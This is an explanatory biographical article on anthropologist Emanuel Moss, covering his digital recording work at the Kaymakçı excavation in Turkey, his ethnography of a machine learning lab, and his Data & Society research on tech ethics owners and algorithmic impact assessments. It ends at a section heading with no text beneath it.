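# Emanuel Moss: an anthropologist's career from archaeology to Data & Society and Intel Labs

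## Who is Emanuel Moss, and what did he do before he studied AI?

Emanuel Moss is an American anthropologist who studies how people make machine learning systems and who is accountable for what those systems do. He works at Intel Labs, the chip maker's research arm. His contributor page at the online magazine Public Books, *Emanuel Moss*, calls him an "anthropologist of AI and computing". He is also a lecturer in data science, according to the University of Virginia School of Data Science's page *Emanuel Moss*. Before he studied AI, he spent years mapping and recording places, some of them several thousand years old.

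| When | Study | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Master's degree, Brandeis University | |
| 2014–2015 | Doctoral student, City University of New York (CUNY) | Digital recording at Kaymakçı, an excavation in Turkey; co-author of a paper on it |
| 2017–2019 | Fieldwork for the dissertation | Research analyst at Data & Society (by March 2019) |
| January 2021 | Doctoral candidate | Researcher at Data & Society |
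| September 2021 | Doctorate in anthropology | |
| Later | | Cornell Tech; now Intel Labs and the University of Virginia |

Moss was already doing professional research on AI at Data & Society, a research institute concerned with the social effects of data and automation, while he wrote his doctoral dissertation. A conference biography, O'Reilly's *Emanuel Moss* (2019), lists him in both roles at once, as does *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021).

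Moss's CUNY profile page, *Emanuel Moss*, lists a bachelor's degree in anthropology from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, followed by a certificate from Penn State in geographic information systems (GIS), the software that stores and analyses data by location. It then lists a master's in global studies from Brandeis, a second master's, in anthropology, from Hunter College, and an MPhil from the CUNY Graduate Center, where he went on to the doctorate. American universities commonly teach archaeology as a branch of anthropology, so his two careers are more closely related than they look.

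The GIS certificate matches the work he did next. O'Reilly describes him as a former "digital and spatial information specialist" on archaeological and environmental projects in the United States and Turkey. Competition Policy International's *Emanuel Moss* specifies that the American work involved cultural heritage projects and environmental impact assessments, which study how a proposed development may affect its surroundings. Years later, Moss wrote about impact assessments for algorithms. Neither biography names an employer, a site or a year for the American work, but the Turkish work is much better documented.

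### Turning a dig into data

Kaymakçı is a fortified Bronze Age settlement on a ridge in the Marmara Lake basin of western Turkey. Its walls enclose a citadel of 8.6 hectares, and its inhabitants had abandoned it by about 1200 BC. Nobody built there afterwards, so excavators can reach the Bronze Age layers without digging through later remains. Christopher Roosevelt and Christina Luke, then both at Boston University, led the first season of excavation in the summer of 2014.

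At an archaeological site, the position of each layer and object shows what came before what. Digging destroys that evidence, so whatever the excavators fail to record is lost. Archaeologists traditionally record it with tape measures, string, levels and pencil drawings to scale. *Excavation is Destruction Digitization* (Roosevelt, Cobb and colleagues, 2015), which Moss co-wrote, describes a system that replaced all of these tools.

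Its basic unit is the "spatial context": one body of material, such as the fill of a pit or a single notable find, that the excavators remove and record as one piece. They must take a context out completely before they open the one underneath. The paper follows the procedure through a circular stone-lined pit, which the team provisionally called a granary. (Boston University's *Picturing a Long-Gone Citadel*, a magazine feature on the 2014 season, put its capacity at four metric tons of wheat or more, roughly a year's food for 12 people.)

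After the excavators cleared the layer that covered the pit, they set out 15 coded targets. These are laminated plastic markers about the size of an iPhone, each with a number that software can recognise in a photograph. The team took 47 overlapping photographs of the exposed surface. They also measured the position of every target with a "real-time kinematic" satellite receiver, which corrects the satellite signal against a reference station, reducing the error to centimetres.

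The photographs and coordinates went over a wireless link to a server in a village 6.5 kilometres away, where a team member ran photogrammetry software. The software finds the same physical points in many photographs. It calculates where the camera stood and where each point lies in three dimensions from how the points shift between pictures. Photographs alone give the right shape but no reliable size or location, so the software gets both by matching the targets to their measured coordinates and fitting the whole model to the map.

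The model yielded an orthophoto, an overhead image corrected for perspective distortion, which works as a scale plan. The excavator opened it on a tablet in the trench, created a database record for the next deposit, traced the deposit's edge with a stylus and dug. When the sediment changed after a few centimetres, the excavator closed that context, the team photographed the new surface (4 targets and 43 images this time), and the cycle started again.

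By the time the excavators reached the stone-paved floor, they had removed four fills and recorded five surfaces. The bottom of each fill was also the top of the one beneath it, so a technician could use a program to join the two surfaces bounding each fill into a solid digital block. The four blocks fit together into a model of everything the excavators had taken out of the pit.

The database linked all this through a numbering scheme. Area 81.551 is a ten-metre square on the map grid, 81.551.2 is the second context dug there, and 81.551.2.7 might be a spindle whorl found in it. The label on the whorl therefore shows which square and deposit it came from. Around ten people at a time worked in the central database from the trenches and laboratories, over a solar-powered network at the site. Supervisors also kept written journals and made short daily videos to explain what they had done and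 why.

Little has been published about Moss's own part in the work. Boston University reports that he worked alongside Brandon Olson, then a doctoral student there, recording the targets' coordinates with the satellite equipment, which fixed the models to real positions on the ground. He is also listed third of five authors on the 2015 paper, but it has no breakdown of who designed the system, and he is not among the four people thanked in it as excavation supervisors. He was one of a handful of people who ran the system in its first season and then explained it in print, but the evidence doesn't support calling him its inventor.

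### "Excavation is digitization"

The paper's title rewrites an old saying in archaeology, "excavation is destruction", which teachers use to urge students to take careful notes. In the view of Roosevelt and colleagues, an excavator's judgement enters the record from the first stroke of the trowel, and better technology can at most record with great care what the excavator did. Near the start, they reject the idea that digging no longer destroys anything because a perfect copy survives on a server, and they do not claim "the preservation of a pristine, objective archaeological record". They also criticise colleagues who slide from "our data are better" to "our data are objective".

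The software can model a boundary's position precisely even if the excavator was wrong to see a boundary there. The granary is recorded as having four fills because one excavator looked at the sediment and decided there were four. Another might have seen three, and the software would have modelled three blocks just as exactly. Nothing in the geometry would have revealed the disagreement.

Later in the paper, the authors are more enthusiastic. They say that the system goes a long way towards mitigating the destruction, and that publishing the data openly will allow the reproducibility that makes archaeology a science. I don't think this contradicts their earlier position outright, but it needs a qualification they leave out. Because the dig can't be repeated, other people can reproduce only the steps from photographs to model.

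The practical case rests on accuracy and speed. The paper cites a typical error of 8 to 10 centimetres for hand drafting. For photogrammetry, it cites 1 to 3 centimetres over areas of 25 to 700 square metres and less than a centimetre over smaller ones. These figures come from studies at other sites, so they show what the method can do but not how well the Kaymakçı team did it. The evidence on speed is thinner. The paper cites a report from Pompeii that tablets raised productivity by more than 300 per cent ("however defined") and a 16 per cent gain in a laboratory that records bones. It doesn't compare the team's own speed with that of a dig recorded by hand.

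They acknowledge several shortcomings. The solid models were too detailed for the database to handle, so the shapes and the information about them were kept in different programs. The journals, where excavators explained their reasoning, were not linked to the database records. The equipment also cost money, especially the network, which had to serve a rural site far from mains electricity.

They address one objection, that automation "de-skills" archaeologists, who learn to see a layer partly by drawing it. They answer that the skills shift from drawing in pencil to working on a screen, and that archaeologists use the time saved on measuring to think about the soil.

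### What six years of use did to the digging

That last claim was a prediction after a single season. In 2021, members of the project looked back over the first six years and gave the system a mixed review. They drew on their own experience, one oven they followed in detail and some processing times. They had no hand-recorded dig for comparison, so their account is more useful as evidence of how the system changed people's habits than of whether it saved time overall.

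The strongest effect was on how finely people dug. The database lets users merge contexts but never split one, and a slip of the trowel into the layer below stays in the model permanently. Supervisors therefore had a reason to dig in ever smaller units. But even small units took a long time to process. The computer needed about 56 minutes for a medium-sized fill and 21 minutes for one small ceramic cup, which required separate models of its top and bottom.

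The team dug the southern half of the oven, about a third of a cubic metre of soil, as nine contexts over six days. Some of the thin baked surfaces took 10 to 20 minutes to remove and about an hour to record. Because they still had the rest of the trench to dig, they took out the northern half in just two contexts. This schedule left the finished model with one finely layered half and one lumpy half, and someone who opened it without the notes could easily conclude that the two halves of the oven itself were different.

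Walls were an odder problem, because the system builds a solid model of a thing only after someone has removed it, and excavators usually leave walls standing. A skim of dirt from routine sweeping can therefore become a digital object while the wall beside it does not. People who know the site will not be misled, but someone who sees it only on a screen may pay more attention to the sweepings than to the wall.

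The work also split the team. Those in the trenches collected photographs and coordinates, a laboratory group turned them into models, and few people learned both jobs. The locally hired Turkish excavators, who did most of the digging, were the least involved in the digital work. The project members still judged the change worthwhile on balance, and the system's main architecture remains in place, according to *Digital Recording & Database*, a page from Gygaia Projects, which runs the excavation.

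The 2015 paper was right that recording carries the excavator's judgement with it. It overestimated how much time the system would free, at least for small and complicated features. It also missed that a recording system changes what people decide to dig, which only became clear with use.

### From recording sites to studying people who work with data

The 2021 reviewers worried that parts of the process were turning into "black boxes", steps whose results people use without asking how anyone produced them. They took the term from a 1979 book by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who had watched scientists at work in a laboratory. The book is a landmark of science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people produce scientific knowledge and technologies and how others come to accept them. Someone in STS can ask how a claim became a fact without first deciding whether it is true. At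 Kaymakçı, they might ask how one person's impression of some dirt became the claim "there were four fills" and then part of a coloured model in a journal.

Latour and Woolgar used ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among a group, takes part in its work, and records and interprets what people do and say. It suits this kind of question because people rarely write down the small decisions that shape their results, and often don't notice making them. After months in the room, a researcher has seen the shortcuts as well as the official procedure an interviewer would hear about, and has had time to learn which shortcuts matter.

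Moss's author's note in the 2015 paper gives his interest as the relationship between visualization technologies and the production of knowledge, "particularly in archaeological and heritage contexts". By 2019, according to his O'Reilly biography, he was studying technologists as producers of knowledge. He was asking much the same question about different people. The change must have come quickly, because he began fieldwork for his dissertation on machine learning in 2017. Looking back on that research for the blog CaMP Anthropology, he described the making of knowledge through machine learning as "a collaborative, practice-based process".

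In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *The Objective Function*, Moss (2021) thanks Roosevelt and Luke for conversations that shaped the project and the course of his career. This is the closest he comes to saying that the dig led him to AI, but he doesn't say what the conversations were about, and the two appear in a list of 21 people, most of whom had no part in the excavation.

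## What did he find by working inside a machine learning laboratory?

Moss spent 21 months between 2017 and 2019 among people who build machine learning systems. In his CUNY dissertation, *The Objective Function*, he argues that their work mostly strengthens institutions that are already powerful. The anthropologist Karen Strassler supervised the dissertation, and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, sat on the committee.

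The first chapter opens at the excavation in Turkey in 2014, where Moss was volunteering as a 3D modelling specialist. A colleague hoped to build a database for the whole eastern Mediterranean, so that archaeologists could "run algorithms over it" and find out what people in the past were really doing. Moss was surprised that a trained researcher would defer to algorithms like this. Back in New York, he noticed the same faith in data throughout the technology press. The story connects the dig to his later subject much more directly than his acknowledgements do.

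### A year as the lab's technical writer

Moss gives the laboratory the pseudonym Over the Horizon. It was a New York company of roughly a dozen people that sold research reports by subscription and advised businesses on machine learning. He got in by applying for jobs he was "only marginally qualified for", and one application led to a post as a technical writing intern. He stayed for twelve months. At first he wrote newsletter items and summaries of research papers. Later he drafted chapters of the lab's reports and took notes at client meetings.

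He also attended training courses and conferences, interviewed practitioners in New York and San Francisco, and read the field's papers closely. He uses "machine intelligence" to cover machine learning, data science and artificial intelligence, because the people he met distinguished between them in different ways.

Being there let him see work that was not visible afterward. A seven-week "bootcamp" for people with science doctorates ended with presentations to employers. One trainee had built a program that recommended products to online shoppers, which meant reformatting the data, finding settings by trial and error, and checking the results repeatedly. Someone who saw only the final slide would have thought the software did everything. The slide showed an icon for the data, an arrow to a box with the name of a software package, and more arrows to three recommended products.

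### "Your objective function is subjective"

An objective function is the mathematical expression that a machine learning system is trained to maximise or minimise. During training, the software makes predictions, uses the function to score them and adjusts itself to improve the score. People have to decide how to calculate the score.

Suppose that two programs predict how many stars a viewer will give four films:

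| | Viewer's rating | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Film 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Film 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Film 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Root mean squared error** | | **1.0** | **1.5** |
| **Number of wrong predictions** | | **4** | **1** |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily. Program A is off by one star every time and scores √(4/4) = 1. Program B is right three times and then off by three stars, so it scores √(9/4) = 1.5. A does better on this measure, but B does better if every miss counts the same. Which measure to use depends on whether one terrible recommendation is worse than several slightly bad ones, and arithmetic can't settle that.

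Researchers make an earlier and larger choice when they decide what to predict. Moss gives the example of researchers who have to rank prisoners seeking parole by the danger they pose to the community. They have no data on danger, and people disagree about what it means, but they do have records of who was arrested again, so they predict rearrest instead. Software can then optimise that prediction very precisely, but the chance of rearrest differs by race, and not every arrest involves a danger to anyone.

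In spring 2018, the lab's staff met to choose a project that would show off a new technique. A senior researcher said that "your objective function is subjective", and that the more fully you describe your objective, the easier it is to automate the rest. He meant this as practical advice. Moss took his title and theme from the two meanings of "objective", which can mean a goal or free from personal bias. In his account, researchers choose the goal themselves, and the exact calculation then makes the result look impartial. The exact solid models at Kaymakçı likewise rested on one excavator's judgement.

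### Data performances

At a communications firm he calls Eleventy, Moss visited two data scientists who did sentiment analysis, tracking what people on Twitter thought of their clients' brands. Their program collected tweets that mentioned a client or a competitor and sent them to online pieceworkers, who rated each one on a scale from negative to positive. The program then converted the ratings to numbers between −5 and +5 and charted them for the client's executives.

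Suppose someone tweets "Great, they've discontinued my favourite cereal." One worker spots the sarcasm and gives it −3, while another misses it and gives it +2. The average is −0.5, so the tweet goes into the chart as nearly neutral, even though one worker found it angry and the other found it cheerful.

Each number began as one person's impression of a stranger's mood. By the time it reached the executives, it had become a fact about the text, and "the public" had a "sentiment" that could rise or fall. A company might then change its advertising to raise that sentiment. Moss calls this a data performance, an analysis that helps create what it supposedly only measures.

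More automated versions hide the human judgement further. Researchers score a short list of words by hand, and software uses those scores to estimate scores for thousands of others, based on which words appear near each other in a huge collection of text. Two common collections are Reddit posts and emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The cereal tweet can then be scored without anyone reading it, but its score depends on how Reddit users or Enron's staff wrote.

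The lab made a data performance of its own while Moss worked there. To demonstrate the new technique, the staff built a program that sorted news articles by section and by whether they came from a tabloid or a broadsheet. They collected tens of thousands of articles and labelled them by publication. They wondered whether the distinction was "real, or just in our heads", and turned to media scholars to decide which papers belonged in each category. Visitors to the finished website saw none of this work, only coloured words that each made an article more likely to be placed in one category or another, and could easily conclude that the software had discovered what a tabloid is.

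The program's success in sorting articles it had never seen showed that the two groups differed in some regular way. But the program might have learned one newspaper's house style and nothing about tabloids in general, and the researchers couldn't be certain which features it had used.

Moss takes the philosophy behind this from Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist who holds that a measuring apparatus helps determine what the measured thing is. He compares the meaning of "tabloid" before anyone analyses it to the quantum state of a particle. His cases support the more modest claim that people choose one of several meanings, build it into a system and act on the output, and that soon everyone else has to deal with that meaning too. The physics adds little to this claim. A brand score could also be a bad measurement, and Moss doesn't report whether the pieceworkers agreed with each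 other or whether the scores predicted sales.

### Why a company turned down good advice

Moss and Schüür (2018), in *How Modes of Myth-Making Affect the Particulars of DS/ML Adoption in Industry*, examined why organisations find it difficult to use machine learning software. They combined Moss's experience with that of Friederike Schüür, a data scientist. They blame a popular story in which machine learning is a "modular, bolt-on" part that a company can add without changing anything else.

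Public demonstrations encourage this story. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat champions at the board game Go, which people regard as extremely hard. But Go has properties that make it unusually convenient for a computer, and few business problems have any of them. Its rules involve no chance, both players can see the whole board, a game lasts about 200 moves, and the winner is never in dispute. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly and practise against itself.

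Moss and Schüür prefer the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of machine learning to electricity. A century ago, electricity was so complicated that many companies hired a vice-president of electricity to work out what to do with it. On this view, a company has to reorganise itself around machine learning before it gets much benefit.

The paper's case is an entertainment media company that brought in consultants, including Moss and his co-author, for a day-long workshop. The company wanted software that could write articles, adapt them for different audiences and answer staff questions as a chatbot. The consultants presented some famous machine learning feats and then explained their limits. They used *Sunspring*, a short film written by a neural network, in which the characters keep saying they don't know what is going on. The audience liked the presentation but didn't change their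 plans.

The company's real problem was that its two analysts and one data engineer spent most of their time on one-off requests for figures. Companies often have several definitions of a "daily active user", so two analysts can answer the same question with different numbers, and a program trained on those numbers learns from inconsistent data. The consultants advised giving the analysts time and authority to settle the definitions. The company resisted because it saw answering requests as the analysts' main job. It had already let its only data scientist go after less than a year.

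The writers and editors were the most enthusiastic people there, although the consultants had also been told to "tread lightly" around them because they might fear for their jobs. They had routine tasks they were happy to hand over, and they didn't think software threatened the creative part of their work. The resistance came from the technology managers, whose standing depended on choosing and controlling the company's tools.

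This is a good account of why expertise can make people defensive, but it is based on one client and told by the people whose advice that client rejected. The managers might have explained their decision differently. Moss and Schüür also don't show that the reorganisation would have paid for itself.

### Who keeps the power

Moss's main thesis is that machine intelligence is conservative, despite its futuristic image. Courts still decide who goes to prison, hospitals still decide who gets treatment and banks still decide who gets a loan, even when a risk score conflicts with a judge's view, an alert conflicts with a doctor's, or a credit model replaces a loan officer. The technology seems to threaten these professionals, but the institutions they work for may gain control, because an employee who wants to make an exception now has to justify departing from a number.

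He gives several reasons for this. Managers and clients usually set the goals, and researchers turn them into something software can optimise. In his summary for CaMP Anthropology, he writes that researchers in the field ask questions that "extend power" rather than challenge it. The data also record what institutions did in the past, so a model trained on arrests carries forward earlier decisions about whom to arrest. And some institutions were using fixed rules long before the software arrived. Sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences had already limited judges' discretion, which left judges in a weak position to refuse another formula.

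Criticism doesn't stop this, in Moss's view, because people in the field turn it into more technical work. If critics complain that a system treats a racial group unfairly, engineers can turn the complaint into a task, such as making error rates equal across groups, and solve it with their usual methods, while the institution keeps the system. The engineers also treat race as a fixed property that software can measure, whereas Moss regards it as a category that societies have made. He argues that something similar happens when technology companies make ethics a job for particular employees, the subject of his co-written "Owning Ethics" and "Ethics Owners".

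In his last week at the lab, which a larger company had recently bought, Moss saw how flexible ethical language can be. At a joint strategy meeting, an engineer from the new owner suggested seeking military contracts, and a designer from the lab objected. The engineer replied that the US military was one of the greatest forces for good on the planet, so it would be unethical to deny its troops AI. One exchange is slim evidence about an industry, but it does show why asking engineers to "be ethical" may not restrain them, since both men thought they were.

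Moss's proposed solution starts from the same idea as data performances. Measuring a system's harm also involves deciding what counts as harm, so he wants technologists, social scientists and people who have been subject to these systems to decide that together. For a credit model, an engineer might count wrong predictions, while a rejected applicant might point out that nobody would explain the decision or correct a mistake in the file.

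This would probably produce better measures, but his own thesis suggests how it could fail. A bank could invite borrowers to discuss its credit model and then run the model unchanged. The proposal would need to give outsiders some power to change or stop a system, as well as a chance to discuss it.

### How well does the thesis hold up?

Moss also acknowledged in CaMP Anthropology that the lab was unusually reflective, and that much of what interested him would otherwise have been hard to see. He noted that few studies of this kind were in print and pointed to *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), which examined collaboration and accountability in corporate projects.

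An unusual lab can still support some general conclusions. Its researchers argued about what a tabloid was, then left that disagreement out of the product. Teams that never discuss such questions are unlikely to be more open about their choices. The evidence for the claim about institutional power is weaker, because none of Moss's main field sites was a court, a hospital or a bank, and he relies on other people's research for those. Finding out whether judges defer to risk scores, ignore them or use them to defend decisions they had already made would require fieldwork with judges.

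Some of his own evidence also suggests that power shifts from one party to another. The media company in the 2018 paper gave its data to a supplier in return for a free service and considered this a good deal. In the dissertation, Moss describes how Google's search rankings came to shape what people treat as important information. Google didn't exist before the late 1990s, so its influence is hard to describe as conserving existing power. A court can keep all its power over defendants and still become dependent on the company that sells it software.

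The thesis is also difficult to disprove. A company that rejects its critics can be said to resist accountability, and one that accepts their criticism can be said to absorb it. Moss cites audits in which outsiders used the field's own methods to find that facial recognition systems made more errors on minority faces when their training data contained too few of them. He could argue that fixing these errors just gives the police a better tool. That argument is strong if the owner fixes the system and keeps using it, but an audit that made a police force abandon facial recognition for good should count against his thesis.

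The fieldwork also predates the spread of large language models. The teams Moss watched usually trained a model for one task, with labelled examples and an objective function they chose. Developers of a language model first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then train it further using ratings and tests of its answers. A business that uses the model may only write instructions in plain English and never choose an objective function.

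People still make the choices that interested Moss, but many are now made in the developer's ratings and tests, where customers can't see them. Eleventy could use a language model instead of pieceworkers to score its tweets, but it would then be even harder to say whose judgement the score reflected.

His treatment of value alignment has dated more. Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend or in keeping with human values, and Moss described it as largely thought experiments about machines that didn't exist yet. Developers now test working systems for some of the failures in those thought experiments.

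Parts of the 2018 paper hold up better than others. The media company could now buy most of what it wanted from a supplier, including fluent articles, versions for different audiences and a chatbot, without training a model on its own data. For those tasks, the idea that machine learning can be bolted on is much closer to the truth than it was. But the analysts' problem remains. If managers have never agreed on what a daily active user is, a language model will also give them conflicting counts, and more quickly.

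## What did he do at Data & Society and Cornell Tech?

According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2021), Data & Society is an independent nonprofit. It supplies its research to policymakers, companies, journalists and civil society groups. Moss worked in its AI on the Ground Initiative, which studied how organisations use and govern AI in practice. He went from research analyst to researcher while writing his dissertation, and his website, *Emanuel Moss, PhD*, still lists him as an affiliate.

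During those years he was also a research assistant on Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research (PERVADE), a multi-institution project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Jacob Metcalf, Moss's regular co-author, worked on it too. Metcalf studied how rules for the ethical use of data emerge in places with little experience of research ethics, such as technology companies, according to *Jacob Metcalf*, a speaker biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He also had a consulting firm that sold ethics services, which gave him a commercial interest in the subject.

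After his doctorate, Moss took a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative, a New York City group that studies the ethics and politics of digital technology. AoIR's *CFA*, a call for fellows on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, describes the 2020 fellowships as lasting one year, renewable depending on fit and funding, and requiring a completed doctorate before the start. If the same terms applied to Moss, he began between September 2021, when he finished his doctorate, and June 2022, when a paper listed him at both Cornell Tech and Data & Society.

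### What technology companies count as ethics

In the late 2010s, a series of scandals pushed large technology companies to hire people to deal with ethics. In one, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook users' personal data in election campaigns. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd called these employees "ethics owners", because "owning" a project in corporate jargon means being responsible for it. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff whose jobs included ethics, and two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties. According to O'Reilly, which hosted a talk on the interviews, they were part of a collaboration sponsored by the National Science Foundation.

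One of the 17 worked for a company that sells software to other businesses, where her work included turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting objectionable customers. She also spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising the industry. Metcalf and his co-authors wanted to know how much someone like her could change, and found three common beliefs that made change harder.

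Meritocracy is the belief that people rise through ability. In Silicon Valley, it often comes with the assumption that someone good at engineering will be good at other things. Companies therefore trust engineers to judge whether a possible harm is realistic and to dismiss it if they think it isn't. Legislators who get a technical detail wrong are easy to ignore. When a product does cause harm, the company can blame one person's bad decision and leave its procedures unchanged.

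In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Moss disagreed with technological solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix. He said that many of the most stubborn social effects come from products "that work exactly as intended". Solutionists look for a checklist or a software package that will settle the ethics of a product. One management consultant, for example, said that an AI system would cause no trouble if its makers curated the data properly and checked it for fairness.

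Market fundamentalism is the belief that market success determines which ideas are good and that the market limits what a company can do. A research leader said that staff would skip any ethics process that slowed them down without adding value, because nothing obliged them to follow it. An executive worried that a company would become less competitive if it followed rules its rivals ignored. Companies also rewarded employees for revenue, product launches and clicks, which gave them reason to put ethics second.

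Together, these beliefs encourage turning criticism into technical work, a pattern Moss described in his dissertation. A company has a harder time deciding whether to sell a product at all, since no test can answer that question and the answer may cost a lot of money. But the guideline for rejecting customers is a counterexample, because a company that follows it gives up sales.

Metcalf and colleagues also warn that ethics procedures can make people too comfortable. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers and managers had followed sensible risk procedures, but in doing so they gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. NASA at least had a clear list of losses it would not tolerate, such as a crew's deaths, while technology companies had no equivalent.

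Another danger is that companies copy each other's ethics programmes but see only each other's scandals. A company rarely announces that it cancelled a harmful product, so its competitors can't learn how it reached that decision, but they can copy its published principles and its new ethics team. One engineer admitted that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

Seventeen interviews can show how ethics owners see their constraints, but finding out how often managers follow their advice would require tracking particular products and talking to the managers who accepted or rejected it. The researchers said in 2019 that it was too early to know whether the new roles would make companies more ethical. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), based on interviews with 26 professionals in the field, still described the effect on products as unclear.

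### The ethics owner's job

Moss and Metcalf expanded the study into a report for Data & Society, *Ethics Owners* (2020). They had interviewed dozens of ethics owners, according to *HAI Weekly Seminar with Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf*, Stanford HAI's notice for their May 2020 talk. The interviewees included people with titles such as "responsible AI lead" and "civil liberties lead", and heads of policy, product and legal teams. Some had trained as engineers and others in law, social science or the humanities.

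Moss and Metcalf found that ethics owners spend much of their time managing conflicts they can't resolve. Their own ethics may differ from their employer's. They find it easier to argue for preventing a harm than for adding something that benefits users. A method that suits a company selling to the public may not suit one selling to businesses. Companies also want processes they can repeat everywhere, while ethical problems depend heavily on the situation.

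Most of the people they interviewed also wanted a way to measure whether their work was succeeding, but Moss told Marketplace in *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics* that none existed. He gave the example of a ride-hailing company, which knows a great deal about how a change affects its passengers but very little about people who rely on public transport in neighbourhoods where its cars have become common. If the company measured harm using the data it already had, those people wouldn't appear in the results.

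The job's position in the company can make all this harder. Summarizing the report in *The Ethics Owners*, Fancy (2021) notes that titles and reporting lines vary between companies, and that an ethics owner's place in the hierarchy largely determines their status. Some colleagues regarded ethics owners as a compliance department, or simply an annoyance.

Moss and Metcalf recommended that ethics owners publish case studies, discuss failures openly, work with civil society groups and push for measures of social benefit. In the Stanford talk, Moss also called for regular meetings where employees could speak frankly without clearing their remarks with the press office. Some ethics owners were already sharing cases semi-secretly at informal gatherings.

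Sharing failures would help companies that learn only from each other's scandals, but a frank account could also help someone sue the company, so its lawyers have good reason to keep it private. The recommendations depend on the goodwill of employers whose incentives are the main problem in the study. Moss and Metcalf also saw a role for government, such as requiring companies that automate decisions to explain how they prevent bias.

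### Who answers to whom

An ethics owner can advise an employer but usually can't overrule it. In 2021 Moss and his colleagues turned to algorithmic impact assessment, a process that could give outsiders that power. It is a structured way of identifying and documenting what an algorithmic system may do to people, so that others can hold someone to account. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a conference paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), set out the theory. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a longer Data & Society report with Moss as first author, compared impact assessments in five other fields to see what makes them work.

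Both use a definition from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that audits itself and publishes the results isn't accountable, however open it may be, because it is judging its own conduct.

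Two cases in the report show the difference. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to build dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, and the vulnerable species and historic remains there. They compared the plan with a smaller development and with no development. The Bureau of Land Management, which was responsible for the land, published their findings and invited public comments. It could have refused the permit but granted it.

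In 2018 Facebook hired a consultancy to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after violence had driven more than half a million Rohingya into Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar and recommended changes, and Facebook published their report. But nobody could make Facebook follow the recommendations. The consultants wrote about abstract rights such as security and privacy, and never used the word "refugee".

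### Why an impact is not a harm

The missing refugees illustrate the main idea in both 2021 publications. A harm is something that happens to people, such as illness from polluted water. An impact is a measurable stand-in for it, such as the level of a chemical in a river. With hiring software, the harm might be an unfair rejection, and the impact might be a difference between the software's error rates for men and women.

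Suppose 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply to a supermarket chain. Its screening software wrongly rejects 200 of the women and 100 of the men, a gap of ten percentage points. The supplier then adjusts the software so that it wrongly rejects 150 of each. The gap disappears, but the software still turns away 300 qualified people, as many as before. The gap also doesn't reflect what happens to an applicant who tries five chains that all use the same software and is rejected by all five.

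Which impact an assessor measures depends partly on who has to answer for it. If only the supplier is accountable, error rates are a natural choice because the supplier can change them. If the supermarket is accountable too, the assessor might also measure how long it takes to correct a wrongful rejection. This is why Metcalf and colleagues say that people construct impacts and accountability together. Assessors also have to estimate what would have happened without the software, since the chain's managers might have rejected even more women.

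An impact therefore resembles the brand scores in Moss's dissertation, except that the company has to defend it to someone who can reject it.

Error rates also don't measure the harm that software can do when it works perfectly. A facial recognition system might correctly identify everyone at a protest and still frighten people away from the next one.

The Data & Society report identifies ten components that impact assessments share, along with ways each can fail. Here is how they might apply to the supermarket's software:

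| Component | A good arrangement | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A law requires the assessment | The law is too vague to enforce |
| Actor and forum | The chain answers to a regulator that can block the software | The regulator can only make suggestions |
| Catalysing event | A plan to use the software triggers the assessment | The law exempts software that only "advises" managers |
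| Time frame | Assessors test it before launch and again six months later | They test it once, and the supplier then changes it |
| Public access | Anyone can read the findings | Trade secrecy hides most of them |
| Public consultation | Applicants and unions help decide what to examine, with pay for their time | The chain holds one meeting and changes nothing |
| Method | Assessors check error rates and interview rejected applicants | The supplier's developers fill in a questionnaire |
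| Assessors | Independent experts have full access to the software | They soften their findings to win more work |
| Impacts | Assessors measure wrongful rejections and delays in correcting them | They measure only the gap between men and women |
| Harms and redress | A wrongly rejected applicant can get a new decision | Applicants have nowhere to report a problem |

### Will it just become paperwork?

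Moss and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that a company could complete an assessment like this, file it and carry on as before. If the law lets companies decide how to prove that they comply, they may produce a superficial checklist, and the regulator may accept it. US government agencies already have some of this problem with their privacy assessments, which they can do at any time before a system launches. Critics worry that the results arrive too late to change the design.

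They propose giving power to people outside the company. The forum must be able to demand changes, and the people at risk must have a say in which harms count. Courts can also help. Decades of lawsuits have clarified what an environmental assessment must include. In 2020, for example, judges found the assessment for the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate.

This is a good answer to the problem of empty paperwork, but environmental law shows that a powerful regulator can still neglect the people who most need its help. The report cites research on assessments that overlooked harm to the communities closest to dangerous facilities. According to the report, US courts have also not reliably protected Black, Brown and Indigenous communities.

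Moss and his colleagues also chose not to recommend one arrangement of the ten components, because they wanted affected communities to help design it. This fits their argument, but it leaves legislators with a useful list of mistakes to avoid and no draft law. When they wrote, several jurisdictions had adopted algorithmic impact assessments, but none adequately addressed all ten components. European data protection law already required companies to assess risks when they collected personal data, but let them keep the results private.

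### Four barriers to accountability

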